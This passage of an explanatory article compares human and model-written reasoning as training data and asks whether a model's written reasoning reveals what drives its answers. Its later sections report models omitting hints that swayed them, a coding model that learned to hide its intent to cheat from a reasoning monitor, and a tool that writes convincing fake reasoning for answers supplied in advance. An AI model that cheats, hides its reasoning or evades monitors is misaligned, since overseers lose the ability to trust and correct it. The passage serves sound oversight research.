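The human solutions helped little or not at all. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.4% when its prompt included 20 of the reasoning model's solutions.

Length does not explain the gap, because the reasoning model's shorter solutions worked just as well, even though they were shorter than any of the unedited human ones. Filtering for right answers doesn't explain it either. The team had picked reasoning-model solutions with the right answer from 512 attempts per problem, but solutions with wrong answers trained the model about equally well.

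Style is harder to rule out. Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" made little difference, but style is more than a few phrases. The human solutions also varied in style because several people wrote them, while one model wrote all the others. When a language model edited the human solutions, accuracy rose from 4.5% to as much as 10.0%, but the edits also removed repetition and added reasoning steps, so the gain wasn't purely stylistic.

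Model-written text is not always better. Training on thousands of solutions from a model that does not reason at length brought accuracy to only 11% or 12%. The long exploratory solutions seem to have something these lack, and the team suspects it is their structure.

The human solutions may have done badly partly because they left out some of the writers' thoughts. People usually write up a solution after finding it, and Du's team noticed that their volunteers often gave a conclusion before the steps that supported it. For the fourth version, the team put the steps in the order someone might discover them. This didn't help much, but a reordered write-up is still a reconstruction of the reasoning. None of the four versions was a transcript of someone thinking aloud, so the experiment doesn't show how well such transcripts would work.

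In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested the role of style more directly by having a model paraphrase human solutions without adding details. Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, got 30% of a set of math problems right after training on the original solutions and 37% after training on the paraphrases. It got 34% after training on solutions written by a larger model from the same family, or 32% when those solutions all ended in wrong answers. The 2-billion-parameter version got 17% with the originals, 20% with the paraphrases and 23% with the model-written solutions, so paraphrasing closed only half of the gap between human and model-written solutions.

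Chandra's team thinks that models learn best from text close to what they would write themselves. One sign is that the smaller Gemma model's loss at the start of training, which measures the average surprisal of the text, was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the model-written ones. But familiar wording didn't make up for bad reasoning. When the team trained this model only on deliberately flawed solutions, the starting loss was low, at 0.59, but accuracy fell to 8%.

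These figures are the highest accuracy each model reached on the test problems during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. The main text also doesn't mention matching the human and model solutions for length, so the paraphrasing result is more convincing than the overall comparison of the two.

Familiarity also seems to matter when a model learns from another model's solutions. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned more from its own solutions than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a more capable model. Human solutions may therefore be at a disadvantage partly because they are unfamiliar to the model, and not because of any fault in how people reason.

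Human knowledge can still be valuable when people describe a procedure instead of recording their own reasoning. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, studied tasks that follow a fixed procedure, such as deciding whether two numbers in a financial report refer to the same fact. They described the procedure to a language model and had it write the explanations, so people didn't have to write thousands of them. After fine-tuning on these explanations and reinforcement learning, a model performed about as well as one trained on ten times as many human explanations.

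### People and models thinking aloud

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares models' written reasoning with people's thinking aloud. The team wrote 30 problems that needed no special expertise: ten story problems, ten that involved diagnosing a situation and proposing a solution, and ten open-ended case analyses. They collected 1,346 usable recordings from 236 people. Fifteen text models solved each problem once, producing 450 traces.

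GPT-4.1 scored every trace on 28 elements of reasoning, such as verifying a step or showing awareness of one's own limits. Each element scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. Longer traces contain more of everything, so the team adjusted the scores:

adjusted score = score × log(368) ÷ log(words in the trace)

The adjustment for length leaves the score of a trace of median length, 368 words, unchanged. Even after this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces than in people's. People more often considered their circumstances and commented on their own abilities.

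The traces differed most in what happened when the answer was wrong:

| Average adjusted score | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | about 1.8 |
| Verifying steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 0.5 |

People who got a problem wrong tended to become incoherent, and some said they were bad at that type of problem. The models' reasoning stayed coherent even when they were wrong, so a reader who took coherence as a sign of a correct answer would miss most of their failures. A lack of checking was a better sign that a model had failed.

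GPT-4.1 both scored the traces and judged the answers. It may have marked down rambling answers to open-ended problems, which would exaggerate the link between coherence and correctness in people. Spoken reports also leave out well-practiced steps, so some elements that seem rarer in people may only be mentioned less often.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested whether a model could continue a particular student's thoughts. The study used 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. GPT-4.1 had to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one condition the prompt included only the previous remark, and in the other it also included the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

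The team turned each remark into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The model's remarks had an average similarity of 0.16 to the students' actual remarks, or 0.19 with the extra context. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be at the same step.

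The model's remarks were also more similar to the preceding context than the students' were, by 0.22 with the short context and 0.44 with the long one. When a student said only "Two atoms", the model gave a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. Such long replies repeat much of the context, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated how likely students were to get the next step right. With the short context, it gave them an average 69% chance, when they were right about 36% of the time. With the long context, its estimate rose to 83%. It was barely better than chance at predicting which steps a student would get right. Borchers and colleagues gave the model only brief instructions and did not fine-tune it, so a model trained on real think-aloud data might do much better.

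A model could produce perfectly realistic student remarks without thinking like a student. One student may say "two atoms" after counting them in a formula, and another after reading a hint. A model can learn that "two atoms" is a likely next remark without doing either. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to change the formula or the hint and see whose answers change.

*TraceForge* (2026) trains a model to write realistic reasoning for an answer supplied in advance, so the reasoning could not have produced the answer. The model imitates the style of a particular family of models. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, estimated how likely each piece of reasoning was to be that family's own work. Its estimates averaged 0.66 for genuine reasoning and 0.54 for the imitations.

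### When the stated reasoning omits a cause

This is a safety problem because developers read a model's reasoning to find out why it behaves as it does. A model trained to produce human-sounding steps may give an account that doesn't match its own computation, because the training rewards those steps whether or not the model's answer depends on them.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

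The design resembles that of the stocking experiment, except that the models could read the hint in their instructions, while the shoppers may never have noticed that position mattered. The result doesn't show that the models were hiding anything on purpose. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

Training on human explanations could make the problem worse. People's explanations omit some of what influenced them, and a model that imitates these explanations can also omit some of what influenced its answers. No experiment described here has tested this.

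### Why the text is still useful for oversight

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but it can't easily do a long calculation that way. When a problem is too hard to solve internally, the model has to write out intermediate results and build on them. The text is then part of the computation, which a person's spoken report usually isn't. The text may still be incomplete, but the model can't as easily leave out the steps it needs.

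An overseer also doesn't have to catch an influence every time. If a model mentions some improper influence in 25% of the answers it affects, and each mention is independent of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten affected answers is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The independence assumption is optimistic, because a model may consistently omit one kind of influence, and reading more answers would then help very little. Reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore much stronger evidence than reasoning that looks clean.

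Lightman and colleagues argue that grading each step of a solution is safer than grading only the answer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and makes the model's reasoning easier to interpret. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and never to train GPT-4. A model trained on grades for its steps may learn to write acceptable steps while its answers depend on something else.

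In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker found that a second model that read a coding model's reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the team penalized the coding model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without revealing that intention in its reasoning. Developers who want to rely on a model's reasoning for oversight therefore have good reason to be careful about training on what it reveals.

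Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest changing parts of a model's reasoning one at a time to find out which ones it relies on. Suppose a model checks its work by writing "6 × 4 = 24", and an experimenter changes the 24 to 26 and lets the model continue. If the model revises its answer, it was using the check. If it gives the same answer, it may not have been using the check, though it could also have detected the error and ignored it.
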